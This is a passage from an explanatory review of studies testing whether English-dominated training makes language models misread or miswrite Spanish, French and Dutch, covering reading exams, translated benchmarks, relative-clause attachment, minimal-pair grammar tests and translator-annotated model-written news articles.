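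The gift question comes from a short e-mail. Marina tells Andrea that she works with Juan, that his wife has a new job in Santander and that Friday is his last day at work. She adds: *Hemos pensado recoger dinero para hacerle un regalo entre todos* ("We thought we'd all collect money to give him a present"). The pronoun *-le* can mean "to him", "to her" or, in formal address, "to you". The present is for Juan, but five models chose Andrea and one chose Juan's wife.

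To choose Andrea, a model has to read *-le* as a formal "you", although Marina addresses her informally throughout (*sabes*, *quieres*). English has only one "you", so a model influenced by English might overlook that clue. But nothing in English would lead a model to read *-le* as "you", and Marina is asking Andrea to contribute money, which makes her an unlikely recipient in any language. Occiglot answered correctly, while Mistral, the model it was built from, did not. This difference is consistent with Occiglot's extra Spanish training, but it comes from only one question.

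English interference does not explain the errors on the mosquito question. The text says, *Están por todas partes y pican a cualquier hora del día* ("They are everywhere and bite at any time of day"). The correct answer is that there are many mosquitoes. All six models that failed chose the option that there are few mosquitoes but they bite at any time of day. That option repeats six words of the text exactly, but "they are everywhere" contradicts it as clearly in English as in Spanish.

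The error rates for the four texts also seem to depend more on how hard it is to keep track of people and things than on Spanish grammar.

| Text | Words | Questions | Errors by the eight models | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews about childhood trips | 469 | 12 | 28 | 29.2% |
| E-mail about a gift | 79 | 6 | 16 | 33.3% |
| Message about a work project | 316 | 12 | 18 | 18.8% |
| Theater notice | 64 | 6 | 1 | 2.1% |

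The e-mail and the theater notice are about equally long, but the e-mail involves several people and the notice is a list of facts such as the date and price. Mayor-Rocher and colleagues mistakenly report an error rate of 0.5 percent for the notice; one error in 48 answers is 2.1 percent. Their error counts also add up to 63, whereas the models' scores imply 60.

The models were not given the same texts in English. If a model also failed the mosquito question in English, its command of Spanish would be unlikely to explain the error.

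### Newer models on Spanish exams

Newer models make few mistakes even on official exams. *VICOMTECH at PROFE 2025* (Platas, Bellido and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with 685 billion parameters, won the multiple-choice part of PROFE 2025, the competition based on Instituto Cervantes exams. It scored 95.5 percent without being given any solved examples, compared with 64 percent for the organizers' baseline. Much smaller models scored nearly as high, with 90.9 percent for Qwen 2.5 (14 billion parameters) and 87.3 percent for Gemma 3 (12 billion).

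The exams run from A1, for beginners, to C2, for near-native speakers. Accuracy did not consistently fall at the higher levels, as it should have if poor Spanish had caused most of the errors. Platas and colleagues think the remaining errors are more likely due to ambiguity or to information far apart in the text.

A correct answer does not always show good reading. In one exercise, models had to identify the day of a party, but the part of the schedule with the answer was missing. DeepSeek R1 correctly chose Friday by elimination, because the schedule skipped that day and showed no party on Monday or Saturday, the other two options. Writing out its reasoning in English did not prevent it from solving this Spanish exercise. IberLEF's *Call for Participation PROFE 2026* (2026) announces the addition of exams with images, whose results will be harder to interpret because a model could fail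 by misreading a picture.

### The same exam in Spanish and English

PROFE has no English version, so it can't show whether models read Spanish worse than English. *Bilingual Evaluation of Language Models on General Knowledge in University Entrance Exams* compares the two languages directly, though it mostly tests knowledge and reasoning rather than reading. It uses 1,003 questions from entrance exams for applicants over 25 at UNED, Spain's national distance-learning university. The questions cover eleven subjects, including biology, economics, literature and mathematics. Professional translators put them into English, and twelve models answered both versions.

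The table gives seven of the twelve. A score of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The relative gap is the difference between the two scores divided by the Spanish score. The researchers calculated this gap before rounding.

| Model | English | Spanish | Difference | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.79 | 0.81 | −0.02 | −2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.8% |
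| Llama 3 70B | 0.65 | 0.67 | −0.02 | −3.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 9.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 5.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 26.0% |
| Leniachat 2B | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 37.3% |

The often-quoted gap of 37 percent is a difference of four points between two very low scores, and it looks large because the researchers divided it by 0.11. Leniachat is also a poor example of English dominance, since its developers designed it for Spanish. Llama 2 has the largest difference in points, at seven. The weaker models tended to lose more in Spanish than the stronger ones, but the losses were modest.

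Five of the twelve models scored slightly higher in Spanish than in English. The questions were originally in Spanish, so the English translations may contain unusual wording, and the models are more likely to have seen the Spanish versions in training. For these reasons, the researchers do not conclude that the five models know Spanish better than English.

The choice of questions can change which language scores higher. ODESIA, a Spanish project that compares models on similar Spanish and English datasets, adjusts the best score in each language for the dataset's difficulty. For question answering, the adjusted gap is 22 percent in favor of English on a public dataset and 19 percent in favor of Spanish on a private one.

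### How translated questions create a false gap

Test makers more often translate from English into other languages, and they often use software to do it. Translation errors then lower the model's score in the other language. Plaza Ortiz, Melero and colleagues, in *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks*, measured this effect with 1,194 questions from MMLU, a widely used English test of general knowledge. GPT-4 got 93 of them wrong in English and 141 wrong in a Spanish version produced by Microsoft's Azure Translator.

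The researchers then checked the 69 questions that GPT-4 had answered correctly in English but not in Spanish, and found translation problems in 59. After they corrected the translations, GPT-4 answered 34 of the 69 correctly, which would reduce the gap between English and Spanish from 4.0 percentage points to about 1.2. This estimate probably overstates the effect somewhat, because the researchers reran only questions that GPT-4 had failed, and GPT-4 may have got some right by chance on the second try. When GPT-4 had translated the questions, they found problems in fewer cases, 25 out of 57.

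Some of the errors are easy to see. One question asks for an English landscape painter, and the answer is John Constable. Azure translated his name as "Juan Alguacil" (*alguacil* is a word for a constable) but left the other painters' names unchanged. GPT-4 chose Joshua Reynolds. Another question asks about the "American multiplication table", an expression for the growth of the US population. A literal Spanish translation loses that meaning, and Plaza Ortiz and colleagues note that Spanish has no equivalent expression.

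Other translations produce answer options that don't fit the question grammatically. Platas and colleagues give a question that begins "in the future, 3-D printing technology will probably..." and continues with options such as "change the way people make products". English can put "will" in the question and a plain verb in each option, but Spanish marks the future on the verb itself, so the option should begin with *cambiará* ("will change"). The translation program produced the infinitive *cambiar* ("to change"). Three of the four options had this fault, while the fourth, *se aplique* ("may be applied"), fits the sentence. A model with good Spanish would therefore have a reason to choose the fourth option whether or not it was correct. If it was incorrect, the model's error would come from an English pattern in the translated test rather than from interference in the model.

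### Parallel reading tests for French and Dutch

Belebele is a reading test with the same 900 questions in each of 122 language varieties. Each version has the passage, the question and all four options in the target language, as described in *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026). That study also avoided English instructions by showing the model three solved examples instead.

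Recent scores differ little among the larger European languages. *ÜberWeb* (2026) reports that the model Trinity Large scored 91 percent in Spanish and 92 percent in both French and German, compared with 84 percent in Hindi. The one-point difference between Spanish and the other two European languages amounts to only nine questions.

Dutch is harder to judge. Belebele includes it, but developers sometimes report only an average over many European languages, which can hide a weak result in one of them. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026), for example, reports an average of 83.0 percent over 28 European varieties for an 11-billion-parameter model. The model's previous version averaged 68.7 percent, so scores for smaller models are still rising quickly.

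Good scores on Belebele don't rule out interference. Its passages were translated from English, and translations tend to keep some English word order and phrasing. A model that applied English patterns to Dutch or French might therefore do better on these passages than on text originally written in those languages.

### Who was on the balcony?

In "Someone saw the servant of the actress who was on the balcony", either woman could be on the balcony. English readers usually choose the actress, the noun nearer to "who". Spanish readers, given *la criada de la actriz que estaba en el balcón*, more often choose the servant. Linguists call choosing the nearer noun low attachment and choosing the farther one high attachment. Dutch and French readers also tend toward high attachment. If English influences how a model reads Spanish, the model should choose the nearer noun more often than Spanish readers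 do.

Davis and van Schijndel (2020), in *Recurrent Neural Network Language Models Always Learn English-Like Relative Clause Attachment*, found a preference for the nearer noun in models trained without English. They used LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time. For English, they trained four models on Wikipedia text and used a fifth that other researchers had trained on the same text. They also trained five models on Spanish Wikipedia alone, which serve as monolingual controls.

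The researchers relied on singular and plural forms to reveal each model's expectation. In "the nephew of the teachers that was divorced", "was" can only refer to the nephew, the farther noun. In "the nephews of the teacher that was divorced", it can only refer to the teacher. They measured how unexpected the verb was in each version, using a quantity called surprisal:

surprisal(word) = −log p(word | the words before it)

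They then subtracted the surprisal of "was" in the second version from its surprisal in the first. A positive result means the model expected the clause to describe the nearer noun. The English models averaged 0.77. The Spanish models averaged 0.21 on a large set of sentences, many of which make little sense, that the researchers generated by swapping nouns. On the 24 original items, which an earlier researcher had written for human readers, the Spanish models showed no preference. The evidence for an English-like preference in the Spanish models is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests, but neither result matches the Spanish readers, who preferred the farther noun.

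English can't have caused this, since the Spanish models had no English training text. The most likely source is the Spanish text. Davis and van Schijndel counted clauses that could describe only one of the two nouns. Low attachment was 69 percent more frequent than high attachment in Spanish Wikipedia and 21 percent more frequent in Spanish news. Spanish speakers apparently prefer high attachment when they interpret an ambiguous sentence, but use low attachment more often when they write.

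The researchers also showed that these networks can learn the Spanish readers' preference. They trained some on an invented language and varied the share of clauses that described the farther noun. In every test sentence, the networks preferred the farther noun when that share was at least half and the nearer one when it was 40 percent or less.

A construction that English lacks may partly explain the human difference. Kamerath and De Santo (2025), in *Investigating Syntactic Biases in Multilingual Transformers*, explain that Italian and Spanish allow a pseudo-relative after verbs of perception, such as "see" or "hear". It looks identical to a relative clause but describes an event, roughly "saw the servant standing on the balcony", and can attach only to the farther noun. With other verbs, such as "work with", Italian readers preferred the nearer noun, as English readers do. A model that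 chooses the nearer noun in Spanish may therefore agree with Spanish readers for some verbs.

### Ambiguous clauses in large models

In *Multilingual Relative Clause Attachment Ambiguity Resolution in Large Language Models*, Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025) asked five large models which person the relative clause described. They used 32 sets of sentences in each language and gave the instructions in the same language. The table shows how often each model chose the noun farther from the clause.

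| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.9% | 48.0% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22.7% | 88.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 27.6% | 81.0% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.8% | 21.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.8% | 39.1% | 44.0% |

All five models chose the farther noun much more often in Spanish and French than in English, so they did not simply apply the English preference to every language. English might still influence GPT-4o and Llama 3 somewhat, since they mostly chose the nearer noun in French, where human readers prefer the farther one. In Spanish, Gemini and GPT-3.5 differed in the opposite direction, choosing the farther noun more often than human readers did. According to Lee and colleagues, people who read the same sentences in an earlier experiment leaned toward the nearer noun.

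The same team reached a more negative conclusion in a separate test with new sentences. In *Who Relies More on World Knowledge and Bias for Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution*, Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 in six languages and concluded that the models prefer the nearer noun regardless of language. They suggest that the models may have learned this from languages such as English. But their own results differ between languages. Averaged over three orderings of the answers, Claude chose the farther noun 15 percent of the time in English and 25 percent in Spanish, compared with 20 and 40 percent for GPT-4o and 16 and 56 percent for Llama. The researchers did not test Spanish readers on these sentences and relied on earlier studies, in which Spanish readers preferred the farther noun.

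The results also depend on how researchers ask the question. Reversing the two answer options raised how often Claude chose the farther noun in Spanish from 15 to 38 percent, a bigger change than the average difference between Spanish and English. Models can also have trouble with these sentences for reasons unrelated to English. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) tested large models on ambiguous relative clauses in Turkish and found that the plausibility of each reading influenced their choices less reliably than it influenced people's.

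None of these tests of large models includes a Spanish-only or French-only model of similar size. Kamerath and De Santo compared monolingual and multilingual models on 96 Italian sentences, but their models were smaller and older. The two Italian-only models and the three multilingual ones showed no statistically significant preference for either noun. When tested in English, one of the multilingual models preferred the farther noun, unlike English readers.

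## Telling correct sentences from incorrect ones in Spanish, Dutch and French

OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, can tell correct English sentences from incorrect ones almost without error, but in Dutch it does worse than a far smaller model trained only on Dutch. Minimal pairs, which compare the probabilities a model gives to a correct and an incorrect sentence, show such gaps clearly but not what causes them. OLMo 2's weaker results in Dutch could come from English patterns or from too little Dutch training text, and the published scores fit the second explanation better.

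### Verb agreement in 101 languages

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of minimal pairs covering agreement between a verb and its subject, as in "the boys walk" and the incorrect "the boys walks". It contains 128,321 pairs in 101 languages, including 2,541 in Spanish, 2,548 in French and 2,331 in Dutch.

A program made the pairs in four steps. It first searched Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts in which linguists have marked the grammatical role of each word, for verbs and their subjects. It then counted how often the two matched, to check that the language requires agreement. Plural subjects in Dutch had plural verbs about 99 percent of the time, so a singular verb there is an error. In Turkish, where a singular verb is also correct, the figure was 16 percent when the subject came first, so the program discarded such cases. Next, it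 replaced the verb with a form that did not match the subject. Finally, it kept at most 100 pairs of each kind and balanced easy sentences with hard ones. The researchers spot-checked the results because they could not check all 101 languages by hand.

The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model gave the correct sentence the higher probability. The Goldfish models are small, and each was trained on about one gigabyte of text in a single language, so they serve as monolingual controls.

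| Model | English | Spanish | French | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 9B | 99.4 | 98.3 | 99.1 | 98.2 |
| Aya 32B (chat version) | 98.4 | 98.0 | 99.5 | 98.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99.0 | 98.2 | 99.0 | 97.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 97.6 |
| Qwen 3 14B (chat version) | 98.3 | 97.0 | 97.5 | 91.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 99.5 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 90.8 |
| Goldfish (one language each) | 96.4 | 96.1 | 98.5 | 97.3 |

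In Spanish and French, no multilingual model falls more than a point below the control. In Dutch, OLMo and Qwen fall more than six points below it, while the other four do slightly better than the control. Matching the control does not rule out interference. The multilingual models are much larger, and their size or helpful transfer could make up for some English-like errors.

Agreement errors are also poorly suited to detecting English patterns, because English verbs have few endings and following English would seldom lead a model to a particular wrong form. One Spanish pair contrasts *Ninguno de los dos escritores ha colaborado* ("neither of the two writers has collaborated") with the incorrect *colaborados*. The participle after *ha* never changes, and neither does "collaborated", so a model that followed English would choose correctly. A French pair contrasts *L'argent n'est jamais arrivé*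 ("the money never arrived", shortened here) with the incorrect feminine *arrivée*. English participles have no gender, so following English would not lead a model to either form.

Nouns such as "police" would make a better test. English speakers say "the police are", but *la policía*, *la police* and *de politie* all take a singular verb. A model influenced by English should accept the Dutch *de politie zijn* too often. Jumelet and colleagues do not report results for such nouns separately.

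Average scores by grammatical feature allow a rough comparison. English verbs show number and person but never gender. Across all languages, OLMo scored 7.4 points below Gemma on number, 6.1 on person and 11.1 on gender. This pattern is consistent with English helping on the features it shares with other languages. However, only about a third of the languages have pairs that test the gender of verbs, and OLMo may know those languages less well.

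Jumelet and colleagues tested 42 models and found that chat training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, lowered accuracy by about three points on average. Gemma's chat version lost 7.8 points in Dutch but only 2.6 or 2.7 in English, Spanish and French. Llama's lost 2.1 points in Dutch. Qwen's figures in the table come from a chat version, so its low Dutch score may partly reflect this stage.

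### Dutch *hoeven* and Spanish *ningún*

Negative polarity items are words that fit only in certain sentences, mostly negative ones. For example, "She doesn't drink milk anymore" is correct, but standard English does not allow "She drinks milk anymore". "Ever" is less strict, since it also appears in questions ("Does she ever drink milk?"). *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) contains 12,866 minimal pairs of this kind in 33 languages. It has 272 pairs in Spanish and 1,771 in Dutch, and the Dutch pairs come from a dictionary of Dutch polarity items. It leaves out French because French negation is changing. Speakers often drop *ne* and keep only *pas*, and judgments vary with dialect and formality.

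The Dutch verb *hoeven* ("to need to"), for example, appears in *Ik hoef niet weer het toneel op* ("I don't need to go back on stage"). Without *niet* ("not") the sentence is ungrammatical, and a Dutch speaker would use *moeten* instead. English allows "need to" without "not", as in "I need to go back on stage", so it could lead a model to accept the ungrammatical Dutch sentence. An older English use of "need", as in "you needn't go", works more like *hoeven* but is much rarer.

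English could interfere even more directly with a Spanish pair. *No vi ningún resultado* ("I saw no result") needs both *no* and *ningún*. The incorrect version, *vi ningún resultado*, drops *no* and matches "I saw no result" word for word. A model that followed the English pattern would choose the wrong sentence.

The next table gives the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would score 50.

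| Model | English | Spanish | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 99.1 | 98.2 | 95.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.1 | 97.8 | 94.9 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 97.2 | 94.9 | 93.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 98.1 | 95.6 | 85.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 98.1 | 93.8 | 84.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 99.5 | 93.8 | 68.7 |
| Goldfish, 1 GB of text | 92.9 | 95.6 | 86.6 |
| Goldfish, 100 MB of text | 86.3 | 87.1 | 66.6 |

OLMo got one of the 212 English pairs wrong and about 554 of the 1,771 Dutch ones. Its Dutch score is about midway between chance and the score of the larger Dutch-only model. In Spanish, it made only five more errors than the Spanish-only model. Many of the Spanish pairs test a double negative that standard English lacks, so English does not seem to interfere much with its Spanish.

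The Dutch and English pairs come from different sources, so some of OLMo's 31-point gap may reflect harder Dutch items. The larger Goldfish models for the two languages learned from comparable amounts of text, so we can use the difference between their scores to estimate how much. The English model scored 6.3 points higher than the Dutch one, which leaves most of OLMo's gap unexplained.

### Too little Dutch or too much English

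Of the two Dutch-only models, the one trained on 100 megabytes of text scored 66.6 percent, and the one trained on ten times as much scored 86.6 percent. OLMo scored 68.7 percent, close to the lower figure, so a shortage of Dutch text can produce a score as low as OLMo's without interference from English.

A comparison of Gemma and Qwen supports the same conclusion. Takase and Honda estimate that Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 were trained on text with about the same share of English, but that Qwen 3's included almost no Dutch. In Güven and colleagues' test, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model scored slightly higher in Dutch than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. If the share of English determined the score, the two families should have had similar trouble with Dutch.

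OLMo's results in German also suggest that unfamiliar grammar is not the main problem. German differs from English in many of the same ways as Dutch, and its verb *brauchen* ("to need") has a restriction much like that of *hoeven*, but OLMo scored 97.2 percent on the German polarity pairs. These were probably easier than the Dutch ones, since a simple model that counts sequences of up to five words got 83.4 percent of them right, compared with 60.2 percent in Dutch. But OLMo also scored higher in German on verb agreement (97.3 percent, compared with 90.8 percent in Dutch), where a single program had generated the pairs for both languages. The web has roughly three times as much German as Dutch.

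Interference could still contribute alongside the shortage of Dutch, because a model that has seen little Dutch may use English patterns where it hasn't learned the Dutch ones. To separate the two causes, a researcher would need to know which pairs OLMo got wrong. Unlike *hoeven*, some Dutch polarity items work as they do in English. For example, *Dat verbaast me niet in het minst* ("That doesn't surprise me in the least") becomes ungrammatical without *niet*, just as the English sentence does without its negation. If English caused the errors, OLMo should fall behind the Dutch-only model much more on *hoeven* than on *in het minst*. If it fell equally far behind on both, a shortage of Dutch would be the simpler explanation.

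Neither Jumelet and colleagues nor Güven and colleagues break down their results in this way. Güven and colleagues examined features such as the distance between the polarity item and the negative word, and found that accuracy fell as the distance grew. They also found that scores tended to be higher for languages with a larger share of the web in the Llama, Qwen and Aya families, but not in Gemma and Apertus, whose developers aimed for a better balance of languages.

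Jumelet and colleagues found another way in which the dominance of English might cause errors, even ones that do not follow an English pattern. Models were more likely to choose the wrong verb form when the correct one consisted of more tokens than the incorrect one. Developers build a model's list of tokens from its training text, so a list based mostly on English tends to split Dutch words into more tokens.

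### Native speakers' judgments in Dutch and Quebec French

*BLiMP-NL*, by Suijkerbuijk, Prins and colleagues, divides Dutch grammar into 22 phenomena and 84 narrower types, which is the kind of detail this comparison needs. It has ten sentence pairs per type in its small version and 100 in its large one. According to Jumelet and colleagues, the BLiMP-NL team wrote the first ten by hand, then had ChatGPT generate the other 90 and checked them. Native speakers read the sentences at their own pace and rated how acceptable they were on a seven-point scale. Researchers could sort the 84 types by whether English grammar favors the correct sentence, the incorrect one or neither, and compare the errors of OLMo and Goldfish in each group.

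*QFrBLiMP* (Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues, 2025) tests French with 1,761 sentence pairs taken from a website where the Quebec government's language office explains correct and incorrect usage. Twelve native speakers and 77 open models chose the better sentence in each pair. Larger models did better, but all the models had trouble with pairs that depend on meaning. The pairs are sorted into 20 linguistic phenomena rather than by resemblance to English, but English could mislead a model on some of these phenomena.

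English speakers can end a clause with an "orphan preposition", as in "the friend I came with", whereas standard French puts the preposition at the start of the clause (*l'ami avec qui je suis venu*). A model that accepted the English order might be following English. But it could also have learned the construction from French text, because Quebec French has been in close contact with English for centuries. Native speakers also disagreed about these sentence pairs more than about any others. On average, 69.8 percent of their votes went with the majority, compared with 86.3 percent across all phenomena.

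Individual words provide stronger examples. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, ran ten open models on the Quebec pairs. In a pair about plugs, or favorable mentions, taking up half of a broadcast, eleven of the twelve native speakers chose the French word *copinages*, but eight of the ten models gave a higher probability to the sentence with the English word *plugs*. The counts were the same for a pair about oil, acrylic and watercolor, where most native speakers chose *matériaux* and most models favored *médiums*, which resembles the English "mediums".

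In both cases, the models favored the more English-looking word against the judgment of nearly all the native speakers. Interference from English would produce this result, but two pairs are a very small sample. The models may also have favored *plugs* because *copinages* is rare, and a rare word lowers a sentence's probability. Tang and Qu did not include a model trained only on French, which would help to show which explanation is right.

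### Language models as checkers of test items

Native speakers are slow and expensive to recruit, so test makers may want a language model to check their pairs instead. Tang and Qu studied how this affects a test. They had Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna judge 348 English pairs and 1,693 pairs from the Quebec collection, all of which had individual votes from native speakers. Each model chose the better sentence in each pair and also rated the sentences separately.

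The researchers then looked at pairs that most native speakers had judged as the test makers intended. Gemini's ratings, which the researchers had chosen in advance as their main checking method, still flagged some of these pairs as faulty. The ten open models scored 18.9 points lower on the flagged pairs than on the rest. Removing every flagged pair raised the models' average score by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random made no difference. In the Quebec collection, Gemini's ratings would have removed 426 pairs, but native speakers had rejected only 85 of them.

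The models also scored 13.7 points lower on pairs that a single native speaker flagged, so part of the effect comes from items that are difficult for anyone. But the gap was larger for every machine checker than for the native speaker. Tang and Qu suggest that the checkers and the tested models share preferences because they learned from similar text, but they did not test this explanation.

They fixed the whole procedure in advance, then repeated the experiment with 756 pairs from BLiMP-NL. The pairs Gemini flagged were 13.4 points harder for the models, and removing them raised the average score by 1.6 points more than removing pairs at random. The Dutch evidence is weaker in one respect, because pairs flagged by one native speaker were 8.5 points harder, and the difference between that figure and Gemini's could be due to chance.

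This kind of checking could remove the items most useful for studying English influence. All seven machine checks (three models, each used in two ways, and a vote among the three) flagged the pair with *médiums*, and six flagged the one with *plugs*. A test maker who trusted these checks would have deleted both pairs and lost the evidence that models and native speakers disagree.

### M-GATE and the errors that models miss

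*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) did the opposite and kept the sentences that models got wrong. It covers 30 languages, including Spanish and French but not Dutch. For each language, three professional linguists, all native or near-native speakers, wrote sentences whose correctness depends on grammar that English lacks. They kept a sentence only if at least two of five models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.1) misjudged it. The other two linguists then checked it, and about 83 percent of the sentences passed. From these, the researchers chose the hardest 50 correct and 50 incorrect sentences in each language.

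Unlike a minimal-pair test, M-GATE presents one sentence at a time and asks the model whether it has any grammar or spelling issues. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of incorrect sentences that the model flags, and FN is the number it misses. TN is the number of correct sentences that it accepts, and FP is the number it wrongly flags. A perfect model scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0. Burkert and colleagues tested 53 models in 82 configurations, and models from Google and OpenAI ranked highest. The best score was 0.36. A model would get that score if, for example, it flagged 25 of 50 incorrect sentences and 8 of 50 correct ones, and so judged 67 of the 100 correctly. Most models scored close to the level of guessing, and they missed errors more often than they flagged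 correct sentences.

The researchers deliberately chose sentences that models misjudge, so these low scores do not mean that models are nearly helpless with ordinary Spanish or French. They did not use the strongest models in the main selection, but a sentence that at least two of five capable models misjudge is likely to be hard for other models too. The scores also do not show whether models do worse in Spanish than in English, because each language is tested on its own hardest sentences, which are not matched for difficulty across languages.

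An error in grammar that English lacks does not have to come from English either. One published example is a Finnish sentence that uses *Thaimaaseen* for "to Thailand" instead of the correct *Thaimaahan*. The ending is a regular Finnish one, but it is wrong for this word. A Czech example uses a verb with the case that another Czech verb of similar meaning takes. Each sentence misled three of the five models. English has neither the endings nor the cases, but the wrong forms come from Finnish and Czech themselves, much like the developmental errors of human learners.

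M-GATE could test for English influence if it also included errors of similar difficulty in grammar rules that English shares. The question would also have to be in the language being tested, to keep English out of the prompt. Burkert and colleagues asked it in English for every language, partly because many real systems do the same and partly because the answers were easier to process.

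## News articles written by models in Dutch and French

GPT-4 made few mistakes that clearly came from English when it wrote Dutch and French news articles in early 2024. For *Exploratory Study on the Impact of English Bias* (Rigouts Terryn and de Lhoneux, 2024), professional translators marked every problem or oddity in the articles and judged whether it came from English. They saw a clear link to English in 6 or 7 percent of their marks on GPT-4's French and in 8 to 13 percent on its Dutch, and they rarely attributed grammar or spelling mistakes to English.

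The makers of a multiple-choice or minimal-pair test decide in advance which English patterns to look for. A model writing an article isn't restricted to set wording, so it can produce an English pattern that no test maker thought of, or avoid a difficult construction altogether. The disadvantage of using articles is that someone has to decide afterwards what counts as a problem and what caused it.

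### 550 articles from Belgian headlines

Rigouts Terryn and de Lhoneux took 50 headlines from VRT, Belgium's Dutch-language public broadcaster, and 50 from RTBF, its French-language counterpart. Most of the headlines date from December 2023 and January 2024, and the two sets largely cover the same topics, from a polar bear with bird flu to the program of the Tomorrowland festival. Three models wrote an article for each headline. GPT-4 was by far the largest. The other two, Zephyr and GEITje, are small models based on Mistral 7B. Zephyr is a chat model with no special training in Dutch or French, and GEITje has extra training in Dutch.

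Each model received every headline twice, once with a long prompt and once with a short one. The prompts were in Dutch or French, so that English instructions could not push the models toward English. GPT-4 and Zephyr wrote in both languages, and GEITje wrote only in Dutch. GEITje also wrote a third set of articles at a higher temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less probable words more often. This produced eleven sets of 50 articles, or 550 in all.

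The translators sorted their marks into categories. The table gives the number of marks per 1,000 tokens (here, roughly words) in the articles that GPT-4 and GEITje wrote from the long prompt at their recommended temperatures.

| Category | GPT-4, French | GPT-4, Dutch | GEITje, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| English word or phrase | 1.23 | 2.39 | 2.82 |
| Word or phrase that does not exist | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
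| Grammar mistake | 2.47 | 1.94 | 2.25 |
| Spelling mistake | 2.55 | 4.91 | 8.15 |
| Strange or wrong construction | 2.66 | 2.21 | 2.01 |
| Word or phrase used strangely or wrongly | 14.54 | 2.53 | 0.45 |
| Other remark about the language | 0.45 | 1.02 | 0.37 |
| Remark about something else, such as content | 0.89 | 0.57 | 2.85 |
| All marks | 24.97 | 16.08 | 19.07 |

Another category covered longer passages of English text, which came mostly from Zephyr. The translators also labeled each mark as showing a clear influence of English, a possible influence, or no clear influence. The Spanish exam study did not record causes in this way, so its researchers could only compare the errors with English afterward.

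Annotators marked many more problems in GPT-4's French than in its Dutch, but fewer if words used strangely or wrongly are excluded. Rigouts Terryn and de Lhoneux attribute the difference largely to the annotators, since the French translator used that category much more readily than the Dutch translator did.

### How far the translators agreed

One main annotator marked the articles in each language. To check how much the annotations depended on that person, three translators independently annotated the same 21 Dutch articles. The researchers did not do this for French.

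The three translators marked 187 passages between them. All three marked 125 of these (67 percent), two marked 28, and only one marked the other 34. The main annotator was the strictest, with 170 marks against 147 and 148 for the other two, so another translator would probably have produced error rates about an eighth lower. The translators agreed more consistently on the type of problem than on whether there was one. When two had marked the same passage, they chose the same category 86 to 95 percent of the time.

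Agreement on the English label was lower, between 63 and 77 percent. Some of that would happen by chance, because most marks had the same label. A common way to correct for this is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Across the whole study, 16 percent of the labels were "clear", 23 percent "possible" and 61 percent "none". Two translators assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree 45 percent of the time (0.16² + 0.23² + 0.61²). Assuming that rate of chance agreement, kappa lies between 0.33 and 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even professional translators often disagree about whether English caused a particular error.

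### How many problems came from English

The next table gives the three labels as shares of all marks. The last column, calculated from the others, is an estimate of the clear cases of English influence per 1,000 words. It leaves out the short Dutch prompt for Zephyr, which mostly produced English articles.

| Model and language | Prompt | Marks per 1,000 words | Clear | Possible | None | Clear cases per 1,000 words |
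|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, French | Long | 25.0 | 7% | 36% | 57% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4, French | Short | 25.4 | 6% | 39% | 54% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4, Dutch | Long | 16.1 | 8% | 14% | 78% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4, Dutch | Short | 18.0 | 13% | 26% | 60% | 2.3 |
| GEITje, Dutch | Long | 19.1 | 24% | 26% | 50% | 4.6 |
| GEITje, Dutch | Short | 20.5 | 6% | 24% | 70% | 1.2 |
| GEITje, Dutch, higher temperature | Long | 27.0 | 4% | 33% | 63% | 1.1 |
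| Zephyr, French | Both | 39 | 10% | 25% | 65% | 3.9 |
| Zephyr, Dutch | Long | 59 | 20% | 14% | 66% | 11.8 |

Rigouts Terryn and de Lhoneux report that, averaged over all settings, 16 percent of the marks had a clear link to English and 61 percent had no suspected link. Most of the figures in the table are below 16 percent, and they average about 11 percent if both French prompts for Zephyr are included. The difference apparently comes from the setting that the table omits, Zephyr with the short Dutch prompt. In that setting, Zephyr wrote 36 of its 50 articles entirely in English, and each of those received a single mark for being in English. A reply in the wrong language is not interference, so the average for interference alone is probably closer to 11 percent than to 16.

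The longer prompt largely solved this problem, since Zephyr then wrote only two of the 50 Dutch articles in English. The extra Dutch in the prompt may have made it easier for the model to continue in Dutch. With the short prompt, the other two models each wrote one article in English and had slightly more marks per 1,000 words than with the longer prompt, but the difference was not statistically significant.

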